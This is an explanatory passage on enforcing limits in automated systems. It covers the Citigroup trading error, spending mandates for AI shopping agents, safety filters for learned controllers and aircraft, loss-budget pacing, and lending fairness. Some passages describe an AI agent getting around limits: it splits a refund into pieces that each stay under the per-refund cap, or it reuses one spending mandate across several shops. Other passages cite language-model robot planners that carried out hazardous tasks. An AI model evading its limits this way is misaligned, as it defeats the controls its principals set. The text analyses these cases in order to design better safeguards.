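The same thing can happen with payments. The complaints agent described earlier can't refund more than €200 at a time, but it could settle a €600 complaint with three refunds of €200. Unless the firm adds up the refunds for each complaint, the limit will slow the agent down without capping the total it refunds.

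### The Citigroup error

In May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London trading company meant to sell shares worth $58 million but created orders worth $444 billion. Two UK regulators investigated, and the Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) describes the morning almost minute by minute.

On a UK public holiday, the trader wanted to sell a basket of shares from several European markets. The order screen had separate fields for the basket's value and the number of units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the units field, and each unit cost about $7,684. The trader then checked the value on the screen, but a data feed was down and the software had used −1 in place of the missing price. The screen therefore showed −58,000,000, which was the number the trader expected.

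At 08:56 the software listed 711 warnings in a box that showed 18 at a time. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the Bank of England's supervisory arm, 65 came from hard blocks and the rest from soft ones. The trader could cancel the whole basket or override the soft warnings, and overrode them without scrolling down. The most useful warning would have been the one for baskets worth more than $100 million, but because of the missing data it said only that the software couldn't find the basket's value. A final box showed that the remaining orders were worth about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

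The FCA traced what happened to the orders.

| What happened | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The trader created the basket | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks on single stocks stopped some orders | 58 | $248 billion |
| The algorithmic trading system didn't accept others | 7 | $7 billion |
| The same system suspended many more after they began to trade | 242 | $163 billion |
| The rest could trade until the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |

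By the time the trader cancelled at 09:10, the firm had sold shares worth $1.4 billion. The damage would probably have been much worse if the algorithm hadn't been spreading its sales over the whole day. Even so, an index of European shares outside the UK fell within five minutes to just over 4% below its previous close, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

The monitoring teams didn't stop it. RTS 6 gives firms five seconds to generate an alert after a relevant event, and Citigroup's system produced 284 alerts about unusually large orders within about six seconds of receiving the first. The team that normally handled these alerts was on leave. The team covering for it didn't pass them on, and was busy phoning other desks and reading the news to find out why the market was falling. A third team's software had filtered out most of the warnings about suspended orders. It sent an email at 09:31,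 about 20 minutes after the trader noticed a strange position on another screen and cancelled the orders.

The hard blocks worked as the firm had set them, but they applied to one stock at a time. With a limit of $2 billion per order, a basket of 349 orders could in principle have reached $698 billion without any order exceeding the limit. A hard block on the whole basket would have cancelled everything. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, set at $4 billion by the time of the error, but the firm had never added it to the London version of the software. The orders were also unreasonably large relative to normal trading in these stocks. The firm had a hard block on orders of that relative size, but it covered only those that took a different route to the market.

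The FCA fined Citigroup £27,766,200 and the PRA fined it £33,880,000, each after a 30% discount for settling. The fines together exceeded the trading loss. The PRA considered the failures more serious because it had repeatedly criticised the firm's trading controls since 2018, and the firm's own risk and compliance staff had also found weaknesses. It also criticised Citigroup for testing each system separately and never following an order through all of them. An end-to-end test with the data feed switched off might have revealed the misleading value on the order screen.

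### Choosing the number

After the error, Citigroup cut its limit for a single stock from $2 billion to $250 million and gave the London desk the same $4 billion basket limit as New York. That basket limit is about 69 times the size of the order the trader meant to place, so it won't stop someone who types an extra zero and tries to sell $580 million of shares. The desk may have good reasons to trade baskets worth billions, but then the soft warnings have to catch the smaller mistakes, which they can't do if traders are used to dismissing hundreds at once.

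Loose limits are tempting because a tight limit causes complaints the same day, while a loose one seems harmless until something goes wrong. The payment firm can check for both problems by testing a limit against its records and against a plausible error. Suppose, for illustration, that it pays 10,000 shops a day an average of €1,500 each, and worries that a programmer will one day mistake cents for euros and multiply every payment by 100.

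| Limit on one payment to a shop | Correct payments stopped each day | Largest correct payment that could still go out 100 times too big |
|---|---|---|
| €20,000 | 100 | €200 |
| €50,000 | 10 | €500 |
| €200,000 | 0 | €2,000 |

The highest limit stops no correct payments, but it would let through most of the faulty ones. The lowest stops 100 correct payments a day, which would take one reviewer almost seven hours to check at 4 minutes each. Even the lowest limit wouldn't protect the firm. If 5,000 of the shops are owed €200 each, the firm would pay them €100 million instead of €1 million.

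No fixed amount works well here because the shops are so different. A better rule would stop any payment more than ten times the shop's average over the past month. That would catch the error at every shop with a steady income, and a department store could still receive its usual €150,000. A price collar similarly moves with the market. New shops have no average, though, and a toy shop may need a higher multiple in December. The firm could also set a hard limit of €30 million on the whole batch, which normally comes to €15 million, much as Citigroup did for its baskets.

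Regulators leave firms to choose the size of these limits. ESMA expects firms to base them on data, document the reasoning, and consider the type of trading and how easily each share trades. The SEC's staff want a broker to be able to show why it chose a threshold and how that threshold meaningfully limits its exposure. This test is useful because the fact that a threshold has never been reached is poor evidence that it limits exposure.

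A limit can also become unsuitable after the firm sets it. Citigroup's algorithmic system suspended trading in a stock if the price moved too far from its level when the order arrived. In March 2020, when the pandemic made prices volatile, staff raised the threshold from 5% to 15%. Nobody reviewed it until after the error more than two years later, when the system suspended only 8 orders. The FCA found that the old threshold would have suspended more. FINRA reports similar problems at US brokers that raised a customer's limit for the day without an adequate procedure for lowering it again. The simplest protection is to give every temporary increase an expiry time, after which the software restores the old limit. The example firm keeps emergency tightening in place until someone decides to lift it, so that if staff forget either kind of change, the stricter limit applies.

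Strict limits can also create risk, however. In an earlier Citigroup incident, in May 2018, a client wanted to move about 3.5 million shares from another bank, which required a matching purchase and sale at the same price. According to the PRA, the exchange rejected the purchase because it exceeded the €20 million limit for a single order. Staff split the purchase in two and sent the first part, for 2 million shares, with no price limit. They didn't notice until trading had closed that the exchange had also rejected the sale. With no sale to balance it, the purchase pushed up the price, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million. The two orders would have offset each other, so a check that blocks one order in such a pair should also hold back the other.

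FINRA recommends that staff record why they released an order that triggered a soft block, and that a supervisor review the reasons. If staff release 99 out of 100 blocked orders for sound reasons, the threshold is probably too low. If the reasons all read "checked, fine", staff may not be reviewing the orders carefully.

### Spending limits for AI agents

Someone who asks an AI agent to go shopping faces much the same problem as a broker whose customer trades quickly, because the agent can spend money in their name before they know about it. Writing "spend no more than €120" in the agent's instructions doesn't solve this, because prompts don't reliably enforce limits. Payment companies have tried to put the limit somewhere the agent can't change it.

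Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol in September 2025, with the backing of more than 60 other organisations. It uses mandates, which are digital records of what the user has authorised. The user signs each mandate cryptographically, so anyone who receives it can check who signed it and whether it has been altered since. If the user is present, the shop prepares a cart with the exact items and price, and the user signs to approve it. If the user will be away, they sign an intent mandate beforehand, which might allow the agent to buy running shoes for up to €120 by Friday. A separate payment mandate shows the card network and the bank that an agent was involved and whether the user was present.

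The signature prevents the agent, or a thief who has taken control of it, from changing €120 to €1,200, but it can't ensure that the shoes are good. The mandate is only a record until somebody compares the purchase with it and refuses if they don't match, so it also needs an enforcement point. The price and date are easy to compare, but if the user also asked for "something suitable for bad knees", a model or a person will have to judge whether the shoes qualify.

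In April 2025, Visa announced Intelligent Commerce and Mastercard announced Agent Pay. Both give the agent a token, a substitute for the card number that works only for that agent. The bank or network can then decline a payment outside the cardholder's limits regardless of what the agent does, and the cardholder can cancel the token without cancelling the card. In October 2025, Visa introduced its Trusted Agent Protocol, in which agents sign their requests so that a shop can distinguish an approved agent from an unknown bot. A token that limits the agent's spending can be combined with a mandate that records what the user wanted.

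Under any of these schemes, the bank or payment firm has to keep a running total for each mandate, because no single shop can see what the agent buys elsewhere. If the agent shows the same €120 mandate to five shops at once, each sale can be within the limit while the user spends €600. The bank or payment firm should also follow the SEC's approach and count each purchase when it approves the payment. A shop may not collect the money until it sends the shoes two days later, and if the total isn't updated until then, the agent could buy several more pairs in the meantime.

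## Safety filters around learned controllers

A safety limit on a moving machine has to take effect well before the harm. Software can block an oversized payment at the last moment, but a car travelling at 20 metres a second will hit a wall one metre ahead however hard it brakes. The software applying the limit therefore has to predict what the machine will still be able to do a few seconds later.

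A controller, the software that chooses the steering, braking or arm movements, is harder to verify when it is a neural network that learned from examples or by trial and error. It may be very capable, but nobody can check how it would respond to every situation. Engineers can leave the controller unverified and put a safety filter after it, a simpler component that they have verified. The controller proposes an action, and the filter passes it on, alters it or replaces it. This enforcement point is attractive because a proof about the filter holds however badly the controller behaves, as long as the proof's assumptions are true.

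### Switching to a backup controller

In the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, the filter is a switch between two controllers. The advanced controller does the job well but is unverified. The backup controller performs only a simple task, such as bringing the machine to a halt, but engineers have proved that it works from a known set of situations. In each cycle, a decision module predicts where the advanced controller's proposed action would leave the machine at the start of the next cycle. If the backup could still keep the machine safe from there, the module lets the action through. Otherwise, the backup takes over immediately.

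Suppose a warehouse robot travels at 2 metres a second, brakes at 2 m/s² and runs ten control cycles a second. It needs 1 metre to stop and covers 0.2 metres in a cycle. When the robot is 1.5 metres from a wall, the safety filter lets it continue because it will still have 1.3 metres after the next cycle. At 1.1 metres, another cycle would leave only 0.9 metres, so the backup controller brakes while the robot still has room to stop.

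Engineers can use Simplex with almost any advanced controller, because the module only needs the proposed action. However, the backup controller usually abandons the task. The module also needs a stricter test for returning control to the advanced controller than for taking it away, or the robot will switch abruptly back and forth between the two near the boundary.

### Removing dangerous actions

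Shielding, which Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues proposed for reinforcement learning in 2018, removes dangerous actions and leaves the controller free to choose among the rest. It suits problems that engineers can describe as a finite list of situations and actions.

Suppose a robot works in an aisle that leads to a slippery ramp, and the ramp ends at the edge of a loading dock. The robot can't stop or turn on the ramp. Before the robot starts, a software shield works backwards from the forbidden outcome, a fall from the dock. Every action at the bottom of the ramp leads to a fall, so the shield marks that position as unsafe. Every action at the top leads to the bottom, so the shield marks the top as unsafe too. In the aisle, driving forward leads to the top of the ramp, but turning round doesn't, so the aisle stays safe and the shield removes "forward" from the actions available there.

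While the robot is working, the shield only has to look up the permitted actions for its current position, which is fast. The shield can give this list to the controller before the controller chooses an action, or it can check the controller's choice and replace it if it isn't on the list.

The calculation beforehand takes the most computation. A robot described by ten measurements, each with 100 possible values, has 10²⁰ possible states, far too many to check one at a time. Engineers can use a coarser description that groups states together, but the shield must then treat a whole group as unsafe if any state in it is, so it will forbid some harmless actions.

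### Making the smallest change

Control barrier functions avoid the list of states and suit machines that move continuously. Engineers first describe how the machine moves:

ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u

Here x is the machine's state, such as its position and speed, ẋ is the state's rate of change, and u is the command sent to the motors or brakes. The function f gives the change with no command, and g gives the effect of the command.

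They then choose a function h(x) that is zero or more when the state is safe and negative when it isn't. The barrier condition is

∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −αh(x),

where ∇h(x), the gradient, gives how quickly h changes with each part of the state, and α is a positive constant. The left side is the rate at which h would change under the command u. Far from danger, h is large and the condition lets it fall quickly. At the boundary h is zero, so it may not fall at all. A machine that starts in the safe set and always meets the condition therefore stays there.

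In each cycle, the filter solves an optimisation problem:

minimise ‖u − u₀‖² over all u in U, subject to the barrier condition.

The controller proposes the command u₀, U is the set of commands the machine can carry out, and ‖u − u₀‖² is the squared size of the change. If the proposal already meets the condition, the filter leaves it unchanged. Because the condition is linear in u, a small computer can solve this problem many times a second.

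Finding a suitable h is much harder, because some command in U has to meet the condition in every safe state. One approach is Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, which *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) covers alongside barrier functions. This method calculates the states from which the machine can avoid danger even under worst-case disturbances, such as wind, but the computation grows very quickly with the number of measurements.

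Researchers have therefore started to train the filter too. *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2026) uses adversarial reinforcement learning, in which one program learns to control the machine while another learns to disturb it. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) pairs a learned filter with a statistical method that adjusts its uncertainty estimates as new errors come in. Both approaches are sensible, but learning the filter removes part of its benefit, because somebody now has to verify a second network.

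### Braking as a safety condition

A car travelling at speed v that brakes at a constant rate b needs a distance of v²/(2b) to stop. At 20 m/s (72 km/h) with braking of 6 m/s², that is about 33 metres. Putting a human in the loop who takes 1.5 seconds to react adds 30 metres, almost half of the resulting 63-metre total. If the obstacle is 50 metres away, software that brakes at once can stop the car with 17 metres to spare, while a car that waits for the human to react would hit the obstacle at about 46 km/h.

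Ignoring the software's own delay, the safety function for a gap of d metres to a stationary obstacle is

h = d − v²/(2b),

the distance left over after an emergency stop. The gap shrinks at v metres a second, and braking at a rate a reduces the stopping distance. Putting these into the barrier condition gives

a ≥ b(1 − αh/v).

The table shows what the filter requires at 20 m/s, with b at 6 m/s² and α at 0.5 per second.

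| Gap to the obstacle | Distance to spare, h | What the filter requires |
|---|---|---|
| 80 m | 46.7 m | Acceleration of no more than 1 m/s² |
| 60 m | 26.7 m | Braking of at least 2 m/s² |
| 50 m | 16.7 m | Braking of at least 3.5 m/s² |
| 40 m | 6.7 m | Braking of at least 5 m/s² |
| 30 m | −3.3 m | Braking of 6.5 m/s², more than the brakes can deliver |

A Simplex switch would let the car continue at full speed until the gap was just over 33 metres, then brake as hard as possible. The barrier function intervenes sooner but spreads the braking out, which is more comfortable. A larger α makes it intervene later and brake harder.

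In traffic, the obstacle is usually another moving car. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of the driving-technology company Mobileye published in 2017, sets a minimum gap behind it:

d = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)²/(2b₁) − v𝒻²/(2b₂)

The speeds of the rear and front cars are vᵣ and v𝒻. The rear car might accelerate at up to a during the response time ρ, and then it brakes at b₁ or harder. The front car brakes at no more than b₂. If the formula gives a negative number, the minimum gap is zero.

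Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s. The rear car takes 0.5 seconds to respond, might accelerate at 2 m/s² during that time, and then brakes at 6 m/s², while the front car brakes at 8 m/s². The minimum gap is 10 + 0.25 + 36.75 − 25, or 22 metres. With a response time of 1.5 seconds, it rises to about 51 metres.

The name refers to how the model assigns blame. If another driver cuts in and leaves a gap of 12 metres, the rear car hasn't broken the rule, but it must brake until the gap is safe again. The model also has rules for sideways distance, right of way and places where a car can't see far enough ahead. If the model's assumptions hold, a car that follows the rules won't cause a crash, though it may still be involved in one.

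The braking rates and response time assumed in a safety filter are partly policy choices. If the car in front can brake at 10 m/s² instead of 8, the minimum gap grows from 22 to 27 metres. Assuming 10 everywhere would be safer against a sudden stop, but the larger gap would lead more drivers to cut in. A company's safety committee can approve these values and ask how often real traffic falls outside them.

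Traffic law usually states the duty less exactly, requiring drivers to keep far enough back to stop if the car in front brakes suddenly. Researchers, including Matthias Althoff's group in Munich, have translated such rules into temporal logic, a formal language for stating when something must be true. For example, a rule might require that at every moment, if another car is ahead in the same lane and didn't cut in during the last three seconds, the gap is at least d. This turns the formula into a legal test with an exception, and software can check a recorded or planned drive against it. As with any coded law, someone has to decide details such as how long the exception lasts.

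### The Air Force's automatic pull-up

The best field evidence for this kind of filter comes from fighter aircraft, where the unverified controller is the pilot. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024), an article from the US Air Force's research laboratory, attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to controlled flight into terrain, in which a working aircraft hits the ground. The pilot may be disoriented in cloud or unconscious after a tight turn. The Air Force uses the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) to prevent these crashes.

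The system works much like Simplex. It predicts the path the aircraft would take if it began an escape now, and compares that path with a digital map of the terrain. If escape is about to become impossible, an autopilot rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up at five times the force of gravity (5 G) and then returns control to the pilot. Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery* describes how a student lost consciousness in a turn of more than 8 G and his aircraft fell from over three miles to under 4,400 feet in seconds. His instructor could only call out over the radio until the system recovered the aircraft.

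Designers gave the system three requirements in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere with the pilot, and prevent collisions. Avoiding interference ranks above preventing collisions because pilots can switch the system off, and if it kept interfering with low-level flights, it would soon be off when a pilot needed it. Earlier systems that only sounded a warning also gave false alarms, and they could not help an unconscious pilot.

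To find out what pilots would tolerate, the developers had them fly towards terrain and pull up at their own comfort limit. The pilots then rated their anxiety to show whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they meant to. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, explain that the developers measured this limit in time, while earlier work had used height above the ground. The "nuisance budget" is the time between the point when a pull-up stops being a nuisance and the last moment when it would work. If it were 1.5 seconds (an illustrative figure), all the system's errors in position, terrain and prediction would have to fit within that time.

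Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots and found that the pilots trusted the system mainly because it avoided false alarms. Pilots also liked two arrows on the display that move together as an automatic pull-up approaches. But the arrows could do harm if pilots used them to judge how close to the ground they could fly, because the design assumes that pilots fly as they did before they had the system.

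By the end of testing in 2010, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) had made 1,670 automatic pull-ups on 103 flights without a failure, according to Airman Magazine. Even if those tests were representative, the true failure rate could still be nearly 0.2%. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots in service since September 2014. The US Navy will also install it on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

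Whether an intervention counts as a "save" depends on a judgement about what would have happened without it. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet* reports that the Air Force Safety Center counts three saves on the F-22, while Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the software, counts one. In one of the disputed cases, the system sounded an alert and the pilot recovered the aircraft manually. The F-22 also uses a simpler version of the system with a fixed minimum altitude, so an intervention doesn't necessarily mean the ground was close.

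The 12 rescued pilots also can't be converted into a success rate without the number of crashes that happened with Auto GCAS switched on. A similar omission had slowed the system's development. Progress stalled for years partly because an earlier study of accidents had left out flying hours, which a reviewer, Colonel Pete Mapes, discovered in 2003. The evidence is still strong that the system saves lives, because an unconscious pilot has no other way out of a dive.

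### The same idea in a light aircraft

In *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System*, Hook, Urban and colleagues (2025) tested a version of the system that NASA designed for small private aircraft. It prevented 98.45% of collisions in more than 60,000 simulated situations with a Cessna 172. When they replayed over 8,000 real flights near Los Angeles, they found that the system would have taken over unnecessarily at least once in 34.05% of them.

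Most of these interventions happened near airports, where an aircraft descending towards the ground is usually landing. The software suppresses interventions near runways, but repeated practice landings and training for emergency landings still set it off. An unwanted climb during a landing could be dangerous. The replay may overstate the problem somewhat, because the flight records lacked details such as bank angle, which the researchers had to reconstruct.

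A light aircraft also climbs less steeply than a fighter, so its filter has to act earlier, which leaves a smaller margin between intervening unnecessarily and intervening too late. *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions* (2025) tries to widen that margin by adapting the barrier condition to the flight conditions.

### Robots in simulation

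Language models that plan tasks for robots need an outside filter at least as much as pilots do. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* cites a benchmark in which the most cautious system refused only 10% of hazardous tasks. It also cites RoboGuard, which checks a robot's plan before the robot moves and reduced the execution of unsafe plans from 92% to below 2.5%.

A plan can be safe when the robot starts and become unsafe when someone walks into the room. The paper's experiment therefore compared checks made before the robot moves with a layer that also monitors the movement. Each method was tested in 1,000 trials per task on a simulated arm with a mobile base. In half of the trials the robot attempted something unauthorised, and in the rest something went wrong during an authorised action.

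| Arrangement | Unauthorised actions blocked | Violations detected during movement | Violations that continued | Successful recoveries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 0% | 0% | 100% | 33.4% |
| Fixed rules beforehand | 59.5% | 0% | 100% | 46.0% |
| Separate checks inside each skill | 59.5% | 35.1% | 64.9% | 58.0% |
| Filter modelled on RoboGuard | 96.2% | 0% | 100% | 38.3% |
| Full monitoring layer | 96.2% | 61.3% | 22.2% | 90.7% |

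The layer did no better than the RoboGuard-style filter before the movement started, so its advantage is in detecting violations and recovering from them afterwards. But the detection rate largely reflects the researchers' own settings. They chose the probability that the simulated monitor would notice a violation in each environment, and those probabilities average 60%. The measured detection rate of 61.3% confirms that the program works as written, but doesn't show how well a real robot's sensors would detect violations.

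The layer was weakest at detecting people coming too close, which it did only 24.8% of the time, mainly because three of the four simulated environments didn't monitor for it. Omitting this check may be reasonable in a test area closed to people, but a robot that misidentifies its environment would have no protection against the most serious hazard.

*Harnessing Embodied Agents* describes a trade-off between detecting violations and letting them continue, but both measures improved together in its tests. At maximum sensitivity, the monitor detected 96.4% of violations and none continued. The main drawback of high sensitivity would be false alarms, which those results don't include. The experiment also recorded no wrongly refused actions, because the simulated permissions had clear boundaries. NASA's light-aircraft system also performed very well in simulation, but it did worse when researchers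 replayed real flights.

The checks before each movement added negligible delay, taking less than a microsecond in 99% of cases. Passing messages on a real robot would typically add 100 to 500 microseconds. Many robot arms update their commands every 1 to 10 milliseconds, so the safety layer would fit within that interval. For faster responses, the paper recommends building safety into the controller with barrier functions or using hardware interlocks.

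The larger drawback is that the filter prevents the machine from doing some of its work. A controller trained with the filter on can learn to avoid proposing actions that the filter would change, which should reduce the amount of lost work. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) argues on theoretical grounds that learning can still reach an optimum under a filter. That optimum can only be the best behaviour the filter permits, so an overcautious filter will still make the machine slow.

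### When the filter fails

A filter's safety proof applies to a model of the machine, and the real machine may behave differently. On a wet road, a car's braking might fall from 6 to 3 m/s², which doubles its stopping distance from 33 to 67 metres. If the filter still assumes 6 m/s² and brakes 33 metres from an obstacle, the car will hit it at about 51 km/h. In NASA's light-aircraft system, the predicted path was least accurate in left turns, and climbing to the left prevented 96.61% of collisions, compared with 98.78% for climbing to the right. Engineers can assume the worst braking or the widest turn, but the filter will then intervene more often in ordinary conditions.

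A filter with a perfect model can still fail if its sensors are wrong. If the radar misses a stopped lorry, the filter calculates an enormous gap and passes every command. The filter should preferably have its own sensors, because an error in a shared camera would make the controller and the filter fail together. It should also subtract the likely error from each reading, so if a sensor reads 50 metres and could be wrong by 3, the filter should use 47.

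Software can sometimes detect that its data are unreliable. In early Auto GCAS design slides published by NASA, the system pulls up only when there is reasonable certainty that doing so won't make things worse. Otherwise it fails open, leaving control with the pilot. That is defensible with a trained pilot who is usually conscious. A driverless car has nobody to take over, so it needs a cautious response, such as slowing down while it can still stop within the distance its sensors can reliably cover.

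Finally, there may be no safe action left. If a child runs into the road 30 metres ahead, the filter in the braking example requires a deceleration of 6.5 m/s² from brakes that can deliver only 6, so the optimisation problem has no solution. Many of the simulated crashes that Hook and colleagues found occurred at very low speed, where an aircraft has little ability to climb, and among steep mountains. Two filters can also conflict, for example if one requires hard braking for the child and the other forbids it because a lorry is close behind.

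Engineers have to decide in advance what the software does when no action satisfies the barrier condition. A common method is to let it break the condition at a heavy penalty, so that it always finds an answer and breaks the condition as little as possible. This softens a hard constraint when it matters most, but braking at 6 m/s² is still far better than returning an error. The payment firm rarely faces this problem, because it can nearly always decline a payment. A moving machine has to preserve its safe options by slowing down before it is clear whether it will need them.

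## Constraints on totals, averages and groups

A safety filter for a car can work by checking commands one at a time, because a single bad command can cause a crash. But the payment firm can break some of its limits without making any single bad decision. For example, if the daily limit on fraud losses is €30,000, losses can still reach €31,000 when a gate has checked each payment correctly.

Total exposure is the easiest of these limits to enforce. Suppose the firm advances money to shops and may have no more than €10 million outstanding. It knows the size of every advance, so a gate can add each one to a running total and refuse any that would exceed the limit. But the total is hard to keep current. If ten servers read a total of €9.9 million at the same moment and each approves €100,000, the firm ends up with €10.9 million outstanding. It can prevent this by allocating each server a tenth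 of the amount left under the limit, although one server may then refuse an advance that another could have approved.

For fraud losses, the gate can only add up probabilities, because nobody yet knows which payments are fraudulent. An error rate describes many decisions, so it can't be measured from one. Checking for equal treatment requires comparing people whose applications are unrelated.

### Putting a price on the loss budget

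If the firm spent its daily loss budget first come, first served and ran out at 4 pm, it would have to refuse every payment until midnight, because every payment carries some risk of fraud. Advertising platforms have a similar problem with advertisers' daily budgets and solve it with budget pacing. The software puts a price on using the budget, raises it when spending runs ahead of plan, and lowers it when spending lags.

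For each payment, the firm estimates its fee, f, and its expected fraud loss, ℓ, which is the chance of fraud multiplied by the amount it would lose. The software approves the payment if

f > (1 + λ)ℓ,

where λ is the extra price on each euro of expected loss. At the end of each hour, it updates the price:

new λ = max(0, λ + η(L − b))

L is the expected loss on the payments approved in that hour, b is the planned loss, and η sets how strongly the price reacts. The price can't fall below zero, because a negative price would reward the software for accepting fraud.

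This illustration uses a plan of €1,250 an hour (€30,000 divided by 24) and an η of 0.0004. The third column shows the highest chance of fraud the software accepts on a €100 payment with a €1.50 fee.

| Hour | λ during the hour | Highest accepted risk | Expected loss, L | Difference from plan | New λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.00% | €1,750 | +€500 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.88% | €1,500 | +€250 | 0.80 |
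| 3 | 0.80 | 0.83% | €1,000 | −€250 | 0.70 |

A real plan would allow more for the early evening than for 3 am. The committee would also have to approve a range for the price, just as it approved a range of fraud cut-offs.

The price also tracks overspending. Each euro over plan adds 0.0004, so the net rise of 0.2 after three hours corresponds to €500 over plan. If the price starts at 0.5 and never goes above 2, the day's overspend can't exceed 1.5 ÷ 0.0004, or €3,750. A larger η lowers this limit but makes the software erratic. If η were ten times as large, the first hour would raise the price from 0.5 to 2.5 and cut the highest accepted risk from 1% to 0.43%.

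Because all these figures are predicted losses, fraud that the model scores as safe adds almost nothing to L, and the price may even fall during an attack. The firm therefore still needs the duty manager and the early alarms.

### Why an average can hide a bad day

Pacing treats each payment as separate, but a decision can change what happens next. A thief whose €1 test payment succeeds will probably come back with a larger one. A Markov decision process is a mathematical description of such a problem. It consists of the possible situations (states), the actions available in each, the probability that an action leads to each next state, and a reward for every step. A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost c for every step and a limit d on the expected total:

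maximise E[Σ r(sₜ, aₜ)] subject to E[Σ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ d

Here r is the reward for taking action a in state s at time t, and E is the average over everything that could happen. The usual way to solve it brings back the price λ. The software looks for the decision rule with the highest value of

E[Σ r(sₜ, aₜ)] − λ(E[Σ c(sₜ, aₜ)] − d),

and λ rises while the expected cost is above d. Budget pacing is the simple case in which one decision doesn't affect the next. Unlike the fixed penalties that Besanson criticised, the price λ keeps moving until the software meets the limit.

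The limit applies only to the average, though. Suppose the committee sets it at €27,000 a day and the firm has only two possible cut-offs, 80, which loses €24,000 a day, and 85, which loses €30,000. Alternating between them each day meets the limit because the average loss is exactly €27,000, even though the firm loses more than that every second day.

Attacks also come in bursts, which an average can hide. Nine days with losses of €20,000 and one with €60,000 average €24,000, below the €30,000 limit, but losses on the tenth day are twice the limit. A committee that cares about bad days has to limit them explicitly, for example by requiring that losses exceed €30,000 on no more than 1% of days. The firm would need a stricter cut-off to leave a margin, and would refuse more honest customers. It would also find compliance hard to check, because 1% of a year is fewer than four days.

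### A gap that no single refusal shows

Suppose the firm also offers instalment loans, and 1,000 people from each of two groups apply. It approves 60% of group A and 45% of group B, a ratio of 0.75 (45/60). Nobody could discover this gap from one refusal, since each rejected applicant's file contains an ordinary reason, such as low income.

US employment agencies have long treated a ratio below 0.8 between two groups' selection rates as a warning sign, and lenders borrowed this "four-fifths rule". It is only a rough guide. If a lender approves 98% of one group and 96% of another, the ratio is 0.98, well above the threshold, although the second group is refused twice as often. If it approves 12 of 20 applicants in one group and 9 of 20 in the other, the ratio is 0.75, below the threshold, but a gap that small could easily be chance.

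The ratio also doesn't explain the gap. Suppose the firm approves 75% of applicants with high incomes and 30% of those with low incomes, whatever their group. If two-thirds of group A and one-third of group B have high incomes, the approval rates are 60% and 45%. The firm has treated people with the same income identically, so the question becomes whether income is a fair and necessary test for these loans.

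An alternative to equal approval rates is equal opportunity, which requires equal approval rates only among people who would repay. Suppose 80% of group A and 70% of group B would repay. A lender that approved exactly those people would satisfy equal opportunity, but its approval ratio would be 0.875 (70/80). Somebody has to choose between these aims, and it shouldn't be the engineer who selects the fairness library.

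### Narrowing the gap

Engineers can train for the most accurate model whose approval rates differ between groups by no more than, say, 5 percentage points. The mathematics is the same as for the loss budget, with a penalty that rises while the gap is too wide. The training data need group labels, but the finished model doesn't need an applicant's group as an input.

Separate thresholds are simpler. If the firm requires a credit score of 620 from everyone, it could lower the requirement for group B, perhaps to 600, so that the approval rates match. This is precise and works with any model, but the software must use each applicant's group to decide, so two people with identical finances can get different answers. A safer approach makes the same change for all applicants, such as replacing income with income after rent, if that predicts repayment just as well.

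Monitoring can also adjust a system as it runs. Meta introduced its Variance Reduction System in January 2023, after the US Justice Department accused it of showing housing ads unequally by race and sex. The system compared the people who had seen an ad with all those eligible to see it, then adjusted the ad's delivery to narrow the difference. Meta agreed to reduce the difference to 10% or less by the end of that year for 91.7% of housing ads by sex and 81.0% by estimated race.

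Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested the system with real ads and found that it narrowed the differences but raised the cost of reaching each person. They also noted that the settlement let Meta meet its targets by showing ads to fewer people in the better-served group. The lender could similarly raise its ratio from 0.75 to 1 by cutting group A's approval rate to 45%, which wouldn't help anyone in group B. A committee that sets a target for the ratio should therefore also set a minimum approval rate for each group.

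### US law after the 2026 rule

US law distinguishes disparate treatment, treating people differently because of their group, from disparate impact, where a neutral rule harms one group more without adequate justification. Setting separate thresholds by race or sex is disparate treatment even when the lender means to help. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) allows some special lending programmes for disadvantaged groups, but for-profit lenders may no longer use race, sex or national origin to decide who qualifies, as National Law Review's *CFPB Issues New Fair Lending Rule on Disparate Impact Discrimination* explains.

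The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes most of the rules under ECOA, made a larger change at the same time. Its *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule published on 22 April and effective from 21 July, states that the Act doesn't authorise disparate-impact claims. The CFPB used to recognise these claims, as the Federal Reserve had since the 1970s. It now mainly argues that the Act's text bans discrimination "on the basis of" race, sex and other characteristics without mentioning effects. The earlier rule relied on congressional committee reports, which the CFPB considers too weak a basis. The CFPB also worries that lenders afraid of being sued would balance their approvals by race.

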